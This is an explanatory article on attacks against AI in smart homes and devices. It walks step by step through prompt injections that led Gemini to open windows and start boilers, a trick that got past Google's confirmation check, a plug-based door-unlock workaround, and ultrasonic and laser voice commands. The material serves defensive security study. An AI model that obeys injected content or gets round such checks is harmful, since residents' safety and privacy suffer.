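# Attacks on AI models in smart homes, factories and vehicles

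## What AIoT systems are and how their models are attacked

The Artificial Intelligence of Things (AIoT) consists of connected devices that use AI models to interpret sensor data and, often, to control equipment. Examples include a doorbell camera that recognises residents, a monitor that forecasts when a pump will fail, and a car that brakes for a pedestrian. A connected thermometer that only reports a number is not an AIoT device. *Artificial Intelligence of Things* (Siam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) divides the technology into sensing, computing and networking. According to the paper, AIoT differs from the older Internet of Things because its computing consists mostly of AI tasks and it also uses AI in sensing and networking.

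Nobody seems to have a firm count of AIoT devices. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two forecasts for 2025, one of 80 billion smart devices by the end of the year and one of 24.6 billion connections, but neither separates the devices that run AI from those that don't.

AIoT systems inherit the ordinary security problems of connected devices, such as weak passwords and unpatched software. The AI model adds a different problem. Its rules are fitted statistically to examples during training instead of written by programmers, and an attacker who can exploit that fit may get a wrong answer, a copy of the model or somebody's private data without breaking into the device. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National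 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, sets out a common vocabulary for it. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition emphasizing AI agents on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18, so the 2025 terms are still the settled ones.

The taxonomy separates attacks during training, called poisoning, from attacks on a deployed model, meaning a trained model already in use in a product or plant. An attacker needs access to the training process to poison a model, but may only need to get within view of a deployed model's camera or buy the device to attack it.

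### From sensor to actuator

On a winter evening, a smart thermostat's sensors measure 19 degrees and detect no movement for forty minutes. A model combines those readings with the household's usual habits and estimates a 90% chance that the house is empty. A controller, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, compares the estimate with a threshold of 80% and lowers the target temperature to 16 degrees. It then signals an actuator, a part that acts on the physical world, which here is a relay that switches off the boiler. If somebody has fooled the model into treating an occupied house as empty, the heating goes off even though every later step works as designed.

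A factory valve is controlled the same way. Level and flow sensors feed a model that predicts whether a tank will overfill, an industrial controller turns the prediction into a valve position, and a motor moves the valve. In a car, a camera captures many frames a second, a model marks the objects in each frame, software calculates their distance and closing speed, and the brake controller commands pressure at the wheels.

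The sensor is often the easiest part of the system to attack, because it has to accept whatever its surroundings present to it. Siam and colleagues list the everyday weaknesses of each kind of sensing: lighting and blocked views for cameras, background noise for microphones, and interference from other devices for wireless sensing. These are ordinary engineering problems, but an attacker can also reproduce them on purpose.

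An independent safeguard may come later in the chain. It uses other sensors or fixed limits, so it still works when the attacked model is wrong. Examples are a boiler's overheating cut-out and a mechanical relief valve on a tank. A second AI model that uses the same camera is a much weaker protection, since a sticker in front of the lens affects both models.

### Where the model runs

Designers can put the model on the device itself, on a nearby computer (the "edge"), in a distant data centre (the "cloud"), or split it between them. *A Survey on Cloud-Edge-Terminal Collaborative Intelligence in AIoT Networks* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why no single place is best. Devices have little processing power, memory or energy. Sending everything to the cloud takes too long for tasks such as steering a vehicle, strains the network and exposes more private data. The edge is quicker to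 reach than the cloud and has more computing power than the device.

Where a model runs also affects what an attacker can access. Running it on the device keeps recordings in the home, but gives anyone who buys the product physical access to the model. Liu and colleagues describe how a running chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions leak information about its computations. Attackers can measure these signals, known as side channels, and use them to infer the model's structure and parameters.

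An edge computer, such as a home hub or a server on a factory floor, usually serves many devices. An attacker who takes it over can alter the answers that all of them receive. Tapping the local network also lets an attacker watch or change the readings that devices send to the edge computer.

When a model runs in the cloud, the owner keeps its file behind the data centre's defences. An outsider normally gets only the model's answers, though these are still very useful to an attacker. The drawback of cloud hosting is that raw sound, video or process data leaves the building. How much that matters depends on the sensor, and the usual ratings of intrusiveness are somewhat doubtful. Siam and colleagues rate cameras and microphones as highly intrusive and wireless sensing as low, yet they also describe a system that reconstructs a moving person's body shape from Wi-Fi reflections, with an average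 error of 2.4 centimetres in joint position.

In a split arrangement, the device runs the first layers of a neural network and sends only the intermediate numbers to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The picture itself never crosses the network, but the numbers can still contain enough information to rebuild it. Liu and colleagues list this attack, called model inversion, among the known risks of such shared inference.

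### Evasion

Write $f$ for the deployed model, $x$ for an input such as a camera image, and $f(x)$ for the output. Evasion means changing what a deployed model perceives so that it gives a wrong output. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\, L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes, which are those the attacker can physically make and perhaps those that people won't notice. The function $t$ represents one set of physical conditions, such as a viewing distance, an angle and the light at dusk. The attacker draws $t$ at random from a range $T$ and averages over many draws. This averaging is called expectation over transformation. It is important for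 attacks on devices because a pattern that works only from three metres in flat light is of little use against a moving car.

A simplified model shows why a small change can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "person" if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may alter each one by at most 0.02, which is hard to see. Random noise of that size mostly cancels out, so it typically moves the total by only about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer, which moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, a hundred times as much. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly. The attacker therefore replaces the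 weights with the gradient, which gives the direction in which each input value should move to raise the loss. The standard method takes a small step in that direction, trims the result back into $\Delta$, and repeats.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss against that answer instead of maximising the loss against the true one. $\Delta$ is harder to satisfy outside images and sound. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods built for images tend to produce impossible data when applied to network traffic, where the values depend on each other. Factory readings raise the same difficulty, since a tank cannot fill while its inlet is shut.

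The formula describes a capable attacker making a full effort, but real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

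Devices that contain a language model face a related attack called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the model reads so that it treats them as its user's commands. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack separately, under generative AI, and note that the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. In connected devices it resembles evasion, since both change a running model's behaviour through its input without altering the model. It can also have physical consequences, as when researchers got Google's Gemini assistant to open a window in a home.

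### Extraction and inversion

In model extraction, the attacker recovers a model's structure, weights or behaviour without permission. When the target is the behaviour, the attacker seeks a copy $g$ that agrees with the original as often as possible:

$$\max_{g}\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\, g(x) = f(x) \,\right]$$

$D$ is the range of inputs that the attacker cares about, and the choice of $D$ determines how hard extraction is. Vassilev and colleagues cite results by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible, and that even making a copy that behaves the same on every input is computationally infeasible in general. But a copied inspection model would be a commercial success if it agreed with the original on 98% of the parts a factory makes, however it behaved on inputs it will never receive.

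To build the copy, an attacker can send queries, record the answers and train $g$ on the pairs, choosing each new query to be as informative as possible. For some networks, the attacker can treat the answers as equations and solve for the weights. An attacker can also use side channels, which don't depend on the model's interface, so extraction is a particular worry for devices that people can take home and open.

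Model inversion runs in the other direction. It means reconstructing private inputs or training data from a model's outputs or internal data. Suppose the attacker has seen some numbers $z$ and knows $h$, the part of the model that produced them. The attacker then looks for the input that best explains $z$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \big[\, \lVert h(x) - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

The first term is small when a candidate input would have produced the observed numbers. Many different inputs may fit, so the second term, $R(x)$, penalises candidates that look nothing like a real photograph or recording, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The attacker may start from noise and adjust it step by step until it fits. The attack works better when the observed data is more detailed. A label such as "person" rules out very few candidates, while the intermediate numbers of a split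 network may be enough to reconstruct a particular face.

Vassilev and colleagues use "inversion" more narrowly. They class it as a form of data reconstruction that recovers a typical representative of a class in the training data, such as an average-looking face for one name, rather than an actual training image. The wider meaning suits home devices better, because the picture a resident most wants to keep private is probably one the camera took this morning, which was never in any training set. The distinction also matters for defences, because differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one training record, protects training data. It gives no guarantee against extraction, and using it in training does not hide the images a camera later sends to a server.

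### What the attacker knows

All three formulas use the model $f$ or part of it, which the attacker may not have. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target model. A black-box attack assumes no knowledge of its internals, though the attacker can often submit inputs and see the outputs. Many real situations fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

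Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests, which assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, as a way to measure a system against the worst case. That assumption can look unrealistic, but it is more plausible for AIoT than for a cloud service because the attacker may own the hardware.

An attacker who cannot see the model's internals has to estimate which changes to the input will mislead it. If the product reveals a confidence score ("person, 87%"), the attacker can make small changes to the input and see which ones lower the score. If it reveals only a decision, the attacker can start with an input that already gets the wrong answer and gradually move it towards the harmless-looking one, staying just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A script can send that many to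 an online service in minutes. Driving a car past a sign 1,000 times with a slightly different sticker each time would take far longer, so a low query count in a paper does not necessarily mean that the attack is easy to carry out on a machine.

A transfer attack avoids most of those queries. The attacker designs it on a model they have, then uses it on one they cannot inspect. This works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between one answer and another, though success varies. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Demontis and colleagues that traces success to the target's inherent vulnerability and the complexity of the attacker's stand-in model. An extracted copy makes an excellent stand-in, so extraction is often a step towards evasion.

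### From a wrong output to physical harm

Most papers on these attacks measure model-level success, meaning that the model's output was wrong. Residents and drivers care about whether the whole product behaves wrongly, which is system-level success. The two can differ widely, as they have for sign recognition in cars on sale.

An attack's effect on a system can differ from its effect on the model. Suppose an attack fools a car's camera model in half of all frames, and the controller brakes only if the model detects an obstacle in five frames in a row. If the errors were independent, a given run of five frames would trigger the brake about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so errors tend to occur together, and in the extreme case the figure stays at 50%. The braking rate therefore can't be worked out from the model's error rate alone. A system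 can thus perform worse under attack than its model does, and Vassilev and colleagues note more generally that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

There is a practical reason to look past the model, too. Nobody has a complete defence against evasion. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner got around ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen published defences. Training a model on adversarial examples does help, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy. So a designer has to plan for the model being wrong some of the time, and four questions help to judge how bad that would be. For the three examples above, typical answers look like this:

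| | Thermostat | Factory valve | Car brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the model control? | Heating, within the boiler's own limits | Flow into a tank | Anything up to full braking |
| Can anyone undo the action? | Usually: the house warms up again | A wrong valve position, yes; a chemical spill, often not | A brief slowdown, yes; a collision, no |
| How long does anyone have to intervene? | Hours | Minutes or hours | Around a second |
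| How many devices share the weakness? | Every unit with the same model | Perhaps one plant, perhaps every customer of one supplier | Every car with the same software |

The risk a model poses depends on its permissions, not on how capable it is. A very capable assistant that can only switch lamps on and off is a small risk, while a crude detector that controls a valve may be a large one. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues describe designing systems on the assumption that a model able to take undesirable actions may take them, and limiting its access accordingly.

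Whether an action can be undone is separate from whether there is time to intervene. The owner of an empty holiday home has a day or more of warning before a frozen pipe does permanent damage. A car that brakes for no reason gives almost no warning, but usually causes no harm. Time also helps only if someone is watching and can detect the problem from a source the attacker has not already falsified.

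A weakness in a model affects every device that runs a copy of it, so a sound or pattern that fools one smart lock may fool every lock of that version. Many products now build on a few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a flaw in one can reach a wide range of applications. Faults shared by many connected devices have already caused widespread disruption. Liu and colleagues recall Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that knocked out communications along the US East Coast in 2016. Mirai needed no AI, because it exploited factory-set passwords on a large number of devices.

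## Gemini and Google Home: commands hidden in calendar invitations and messages

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's email and calendar. In late 2024 Google also let the Android version control lights, heating and window coverings through Google Home, its system for connected household devices. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, wondered how much Google had thought about prompt injection, and predicted that security researchers would soon be "having a lot of fun" with the feature.

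*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how an outsider could open the windows of a home by sending its owner a calendar invitation with an indirect prompt injection in the title. The three researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025.

### From the invitation to the window

In the version of Gemini that the researchers attacked, a language model called the orchestrator received the user's request and planned how to carry it out. It then called on agents, each of which handled one service, such as Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Home. Each agent had a few tools. The calendar agent, for instance, could list, create and delete events.

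Google had already put barriers between these parts. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent directly. Each agent also kept its working text private and passed back only its output. But when a user asks about this week's events, the calendar agent's output has to include their titles, and whoever sends an invitation writes its title.

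The attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker sends an invitation to the victim's Google account, with instructions in the title.
2. Some time later, the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent returns the titles to the orchestrator, which now has the attacker's instructions in its context (the text it works from). They direct it to wait until the user gives some ordinary reply, such as a word of thanks.
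4. Gemini lists the events, and the victim thanks it.
5. The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which opens the window.

The wait is meant to bypass Google's protections. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later report from the security firm where Yair works, these protections stopped an injected instruction from starting an unrelated agent immediately, but not after the user's next message. The independent researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated this trick, known as delayed tool invocation, against Gemini.

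The Google Home agent receives a valid command from the only component allowed to give it commands, and the user really did say "thank you", so the attacker does not have to break into the account, the phone or the window motor.

The attacker needs the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. In Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen, a security director at Google, contends that Nassi and colleagues had changed the default setting. They reply that they also ran some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles. That only partly answers Wen, because all three of the paper's home-control demonstrations used calendar invitations. But the researchers also point out that some likely attackers,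 such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, would already count as known senders.

### Fourteen scenarios

The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices. Wired describes the result in a Tel Aviv flat, where the lights went out, a boiler came on and the shutters over four windows rolled up, although the paper describes opening the windows themselves. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

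The home attacks make up three of the paper's 14 scenarios, which fall into five classes:

| Class | How it works | Scenarios, with the authors' risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The instructions change what Gemini tells the user in one conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The instructions alter the information Gemini saves about the user | Disinformation (low) |
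| Tool misuse | The agent that reads the instructions also carries them out | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | One agent reads the instructions and a different one acts | Opening windows (critical), starting the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user through Zoom (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a worm that spreads by email (critical) |

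The evidence for these attacks varies. The researchers filmed the home attacks, the Zoom call and the thefts of data. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's earlier work. They did not release a worm, but they argue that one is possible: if an injected email can steal a victim's contacts, an attacker's server could send the same email to each of them. Phishing is an extension of the spam demonstration, in which Gemini recommended a fundraising page. It could equally have recommended a fake login page.

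Tool misuse is the easiest of the five classes to contain, since an agent that can only edit a calendar can't damage anything else. Automatic agent invocation is worse because text that arrives through a low-risk service can trigger a high-risk one. A user who considers each service's permissions separately would probably not expect this.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. It combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, and an easier attack scores higher:

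| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | A computing graduate could do it |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | It works at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation time | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The victim makes a routine request |

$$\text{likelihood} = \frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

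An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". These scores come from the paper's text, and its summary table doesn't quite match them. The table's phishing row has a 3 for knowledge, although by the paper's definition an attack that requires an email address scores 2. If 3 were right for every scenario, the usual average would be 2.67, which is still "very likely". Phishing is rated one level lower, at "likely", because the victim also has to type in their details.

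"Likely" is a slightly misleading word here, because all six factors describe how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out.

The authors rate financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately, from negligible to critical, and use the highest of the four as the overall impact. Opening the window has a negligible financial impact and a minor operational one, because the resident can close it again. The safety impact is severe, since a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact is critical, because someone could photograph the resident inside. The overall impact is therefore critical, and so is the risk, which is read from a chart that combines impact with likelihood. If burglary were the only concern, the risk would be "very high". The boiler's worst rating is moderate, for safety, which gives a high risk.

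Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. This is a share of the scenarios they chose to analyse, not the success rate of attacks. In their own list, the share is slightly lower, at ten of 14 scenarios (71%). The published figure fits 11 out of 15, probably because the summary table lists Zoom streaming twice, once through the calendar and once through email.

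### Google's defences and the researchers' proposals

Google asked the researchers for 90 days to develop fixes. In June 2025, it published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, which lists several layers of defence, three of which matter most here.

Content classifiers are separate machine-learning models that look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other material before Gemini uses it. When they find some, Gemini leaves out the suspicious item or declines to answer, and Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* says that the user sees a warning. A classifier can stop an attack at the start, but because it is a trained model, an attacker can try rewording the instructions until they pass.

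Link handling uses Google's Safe Browsing service to find and remove web addresses that look dangerous. This doesn't stop a hidden command from opening a window in the home, but it makes it harder to steal data by getting the phone to open an attacker's web page.

The third defence is confirmation. Gemini asks the user before it takes certain risky actions, which now include device control, according to Google's statement in the paper. Confirmation is the only one of the three defences that can stop a wrong decision by the model before the device carries it out. But it depends on people reading the question, and someone who has to approve every lamp will probably stop reading fairly soon. Wen says in Wired that some things "should not be fully automated", but this does not settle which ones.

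Google says that it reran the original attacks, along with many variations, and confirmed that the defences worked. In the short version of its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

Nassi and colleagues have their own list of proposals:

- **Isolate the agents.** Each agent should keep its context to itself and share only its output with the orchestrator. Gemini already did this, and the attack travelled in the output, so isolation would not have been enough on its own.
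- **Limit chained actions.** One request should not set off a series of agents, and an agent that wants to use a second tool should need the user's approval.
- **Track outside data.** If the assistant has just read something from an external source, it should ask before starting another agent or app.
- **Compare two runs.** The system simulates the conversation without the outside text. If the user's "thanks" does nothing in the simulation but opens a window in the real conversation, the outside text is the likely cause, and the system asks the user.
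- **Use simple filters.** Fixed rules can look for abusive language or for the symbol that calls an agent. They are cruder than a classifier, but the authors expect them to be less vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

The researchers also recommend a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after each action, and a way to reverse it. Reversal suits a home quite well because a light or shutter can be returned to its previous state, but it can't undo an attacker having watched a video. It also depends on someone noticing the action, and the researchers estimate that a person who is away might take hours or days to discover that the boiler is on.

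The authors then rescore the attacks on the assumption that the main preventive measures are in place, leaving out the countdown and undo. They reason that an attacker would now need serious AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months:

$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

That is "unlikely", and it brings every scenario down to medium risk or lower. This is an estimate, since the researchers did not build this combination of defences and attack it. The score is also close to 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely". If any one factor were one point higher (say, because the attack took weeks to prepare instead of months), the average would be 1.33 and opening the windows would be high risk again.

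### Keeping the assistant away from the locks

Google had one protection in place from the start, according to the 2024 notice that Willison quotes. Gemini could not perform some actions on security devices "like gates, cameras, locks, doors, and garage doors". Google's 2026 help page for the mobile app similarly says that Gemini can't unlock a door or complete a security action that requires a PIN, and that it sends the user to the Google Home app instead. Gemini can still operate blinds, shutters, heaters and lights. Google warns people there to use these controls only for convenience, and not for anything that could injure someone if it failed to start or stop.

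If software outside the language model enforces this rule, it is a stronger defence than a classifier, because an attacker who manipulates the orchestrator still cannot use it to open the door. One weakness is that Google permits or blocks devices by type. Window coverings are permitted, even though Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact of an opened window as severe. The permission also extends automatically to any device the household adds later.

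A household's own automations can also undo the limit. *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a thread on the user forum of the device maker Wyze, includes a workaround for people who miss unlocking doors by voice. The user sets a rule that unlocks the door whenever a certain smart plug turns on, then asks Gemini to turn on the plug. Gemini's restriction on locks doesn't cover the plug, so anyone who can inject instructions can unlock the door the same way. This is only one forum suggestion, and nobody knows how many people have used it, but other users have also objected to the restriction. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a thread on Google's own forum, one user went back to the older Google Assistant because of it and another asked Google to lift it.

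Developers are also tempted to give language models broader access. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested models in Home Assistant, a popular open-source home automation system. Its built-in interface lets models access only the devices that the owner has exposed, and excludes administrative tasks. The researchers wanted agents that could repair faults as well as switch lamps, so they connected them to a broader interface. That was reasonable in a controlled experiment, but a homeowner who copies the setup loses a useful limit on what the model can access.

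### The second attack: message notifications

Yair reported another attack in August 2025, the same month that the researchers presented the calendar attack at the Black Hat security conference. According to SafeBreach, it starts with a message notification on an Android phone. Gemini can read notifications aloud, so anyone who can message the victim by text or in an app such as WhatsApp or Slack can insert words into the assistant's context.

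After Google's fixes, Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old delayed trigger. But it would still open the window if it had just asked the user whether to open it and the user had said yes. Yair inferred that a security check was comparing the user's last reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the reply made sense as permission.

The new attack therefore tricked the user into giving permission. The injected instructions made Gemini ask about the window in a form that the user would not hear or would not understand, alongside a clear, harmless question. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the check found a question about the window followed by a "yes" and let the command through.

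SafeBreach calls this method Fake Context Alignment. It let Yair control home devices again and start a Zoom video stream. It also let Yair change Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a recurring task, both of which had failed in the first study. The memory belongs to the user's account, so a false entry that arrives through a phone could also affect Gemini on that person's other devices. Yair also got Gemini to announce fake messages attributed to the victim's real contacts. This needs no access to devices and may be more useful to a fraudster than controlling them.

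Yair reported the attack on August 17, 2025. Google confirmed on November 14 that an improved content classifier had blocked it, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, Google made the fix on its own servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the real world.

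The episode is some evidence against the low likelihood that Nassi and colleagues estimated for a defended assistant. Yair worked out the check by trial and error, without seeing its code. If the attack needs an expert (1) and close to a year of preparation (0), but only ordinary equipment (3), the victim's contact details (2) and a routine exchange (2), and works at any time (3), its average score is 1.83, which is "likely". Google used a different set of defences from the one Nassi and colleagues proposed, so the episode doesn't test their proposals directly. One of those proposals, comparing two runs, might have caught the new attack.

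Yair's attack shows the trouble with fixing one route at a time. Google had blocked one kind of trigger, but Yair reached the same window using a different message channel and trigger. Many other channels remain. Nassi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in the name of a restaurant on Google Maps and wait for someone nearby to ask for a recommendation. A printed sign can also carry instructions to machines with cameras. SafeBreach blames the architecture, since instructions and data still share one channel and an attacker only has to look legitimate enough.

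Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish describes how Google catalogues each new attack, generates variants of it and retrains its defences on them, using quick rule changes as protection in the meantime. This is better than patching only the reported example, because it also covers similar attacks. It probably would not have covered Fake Context Alignment, however, because that attack targeted the logic of the permission check.

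A confirmation step can be designed to withstand this kind of attack. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should ask the question and name the device and the action, using a screen or voice that injected text can't alter. The system should accept "yes" only as an answer to that question. A PIN gives more protection, because nobody gives one by accident while ending a conversation.

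### How often this happens

Wen told Wired in August 2025 that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare" and that no malicious hackers had exploited these flaws, but expected the problem to be "with us for a while". The researchers' "very likely" refers to how easy the attacks are, which is compatible with their being rare. Burglars have simpler ways into a flat than sending a malicious calendar invitation, and most don't know which homes have motorised windows. Still, Google is reporting on its own product, and attacks could go unnoticed because a resident who finds the boiler running will probably blame a glitch.

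Google has also been moving the same combination of abilities onto speakers and displays. *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) announced the start of early access in the United States on October 28, 2025. The product has since reached about 20 countries. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists calendars and home controls among the basic features. It also describes an optional setting that keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer so the user can reply without a wake phrase. Nobody appears to have published a successful injection attack on Gemini for Home yet, but it has the features that the earlier attacks used.

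Some of Google's newer features also work against the researchers' advice. Google (2026) announced in May that users could combine more actions in a single command, such as lowering the blinds, dimming the lights and starting a podcast, which makes it harder to keep a strict limit on chained actions. The same update lets users describe an event in plain language, such as a delivery or a particular car entering the driveway, and have it trigger other devices when a camera detects it. An outsider who learns of such a rule may be able to trigger those devices by staging the event in front of the camera, without injecting any instructions.

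## Smart speakers: sounds mistaken for the user's command

A smart speaker is easier to reach than a calendar, where a malicious invitation must first get into someone's account. The speaker's microphone picks up the owner, guests, the television and a neighbour shouting through an open window, and its software has to identify which of these sounds is a command.

Three kinds of sound can mislead a smart speaker: signals that people can't hear, audio altered so that the software recognises words nobody said, and ordinary speech meant for someone else. The first two need an attacker with some equipment or expertise, but ordinary speech, such as dialogue on a television, can mislead the speaker by accident.

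### From the microphone to the door lock

A spoken command passes through five steps, and each can fail in its own way:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | A membrane moves with the sound, and a circuit amplifies, filters and digitises the signal | Ultrasound or laser light produces a signal that resembles speech |
| Wake word | A small model, usually on the device, waits for a phrase such as "Alexa" | The same phrase on television wakes the device |
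| Speech recognition | A larger model, often in the cloud, turns the sound into words | Altered audio produces words that nobody spoke |
| Intent | Software matches the words to a device and an action | A remark to another person looks like a request |
| Action | The assistant sends the command to a lamp or a lock | Nothing checks whether this person may give this command |

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that early voice assistants did little to check who was speaking. The Amazon Echo accepted its wake word from any clear voice. Apple's Siri responded only to "Hey Siri" in its owner's voice, but then typically accepted a command from anyone.

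Some newer assistants use an audio language model, which takes in sound and produces an answer or a device command without first transcribing it. This is faster and preserves information such as tone of voice, but it leaves no text for a simple filter to inspect.

### Ultrasound and laser light

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and speech microphones aren't supposed to pick them up either. DolphinAttack worked because microphone circuits are slightly nonlinear, so their output includes a small amount of the input squared.

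$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,s_{\text{in}}(t) + B\,s_{\text{in}}(t)^2$$

Suppose $m(t)$ is a recorded command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$, and plays $s_{\text{in}}(t) = (1+m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$. Every part of this signal is too high for a person to hear. Inside the microphone, though, the squared term becomes

$$B\,s_{\text{in}}^2 = \frac{B}{2}\left(1 + 2m + m^2\right)\left(1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)\right)$$

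The device's filter removes everything near $f_c$ and $2f_c$. It leaves a constant, some distortion from $m^2$, and $B\,m(t)$, which is the original command at its original pitch. The filter is meant to keep ultrasound out, but it comes after the nonlinear parts, which have already copied the command to audible frequencies, so removing the ultrasound makes the command clearer.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 devices and seven recognition systems, and nearly all of them recognised the commands. The maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres, and was 165 on the Echo, where the test command was to open the back door. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the recognised text matched the command, so a success doesn't mean a door opened. An Apple Watch recognised an inaudible "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise.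 A parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reports 80% success against an Echo at two metres.

Turning up the power of the ultrasound doesn't extend the range very far, because the attacker's loudspeaker is nonlinear too and starts to play the command audibly. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) cites about 7.6 metres in open space as the best range achieved with ultrasound, using an array of 61 speakers.

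An attacker can also send commands with light, from much further away. The small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a laser beam as if it were sound, so the attacker can vary the beam's brightness to match the waveform of a spoken command. Researchers controlled devices from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance safely available to them, and from another building through closed windows. For many smart speakers, a beam no stronger than a laser pointer's was enough. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and must aim carefully.

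These speakers had relied on walls and locked doors for security, because they accepted commands from anyone close enough to be heard. Sugawara and colleagues could use light to unlock a front door, open a garage, and unlock and start cars linked to the victim's Google account. Some services required a PIN but did not limit the number of guesses. The team warned Google, Amazon, Apple and other companies before making the work public in November 2019.

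The weakness is in the microphone, so a software update can't remove it, although software may detect the attack. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) still treats inaudible and laser commands as current threats, and *SUAD* (2025) presents a new ultrasonic attack on phone assistants. These are all laboratory demonstrations. The bigger change is that a command that could once open one app may now reach a language model with memory and several tools. However, some assistants can no longer take the most harmful actions. Gemini, for example, sends the user to an app to unlock a door.

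### Audio that contains other words

Adversarial audio is the sound version of evasion, with a particular wrong answer in mind. The attacker searches for a sound $x$ that makes the model as likely as possible to produce a chosen text $t$:

$$\max_x\; p(t \mid x, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is any written prompt the model receives alongside the sound, and $\epsilon$ limits the amplitude of the change so that people are less likely to notice it. The attacker finds the change with the same small gradient steps as for images, and can hide it inside a song or a recording. Early attacks of this kind tried to produce a false transcript. With an audio language model, the attacker can target the whole response, including a command to a tool.

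An attack is harder when the sound is played in a room than when it is supplied as a file, because a loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the room adds noise, and the recording may start at any moment. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025). They had the weights of their target, the open model Qwen2-Audio, so this was a white-box attack. They optimised four seconds of noise, played it from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model.

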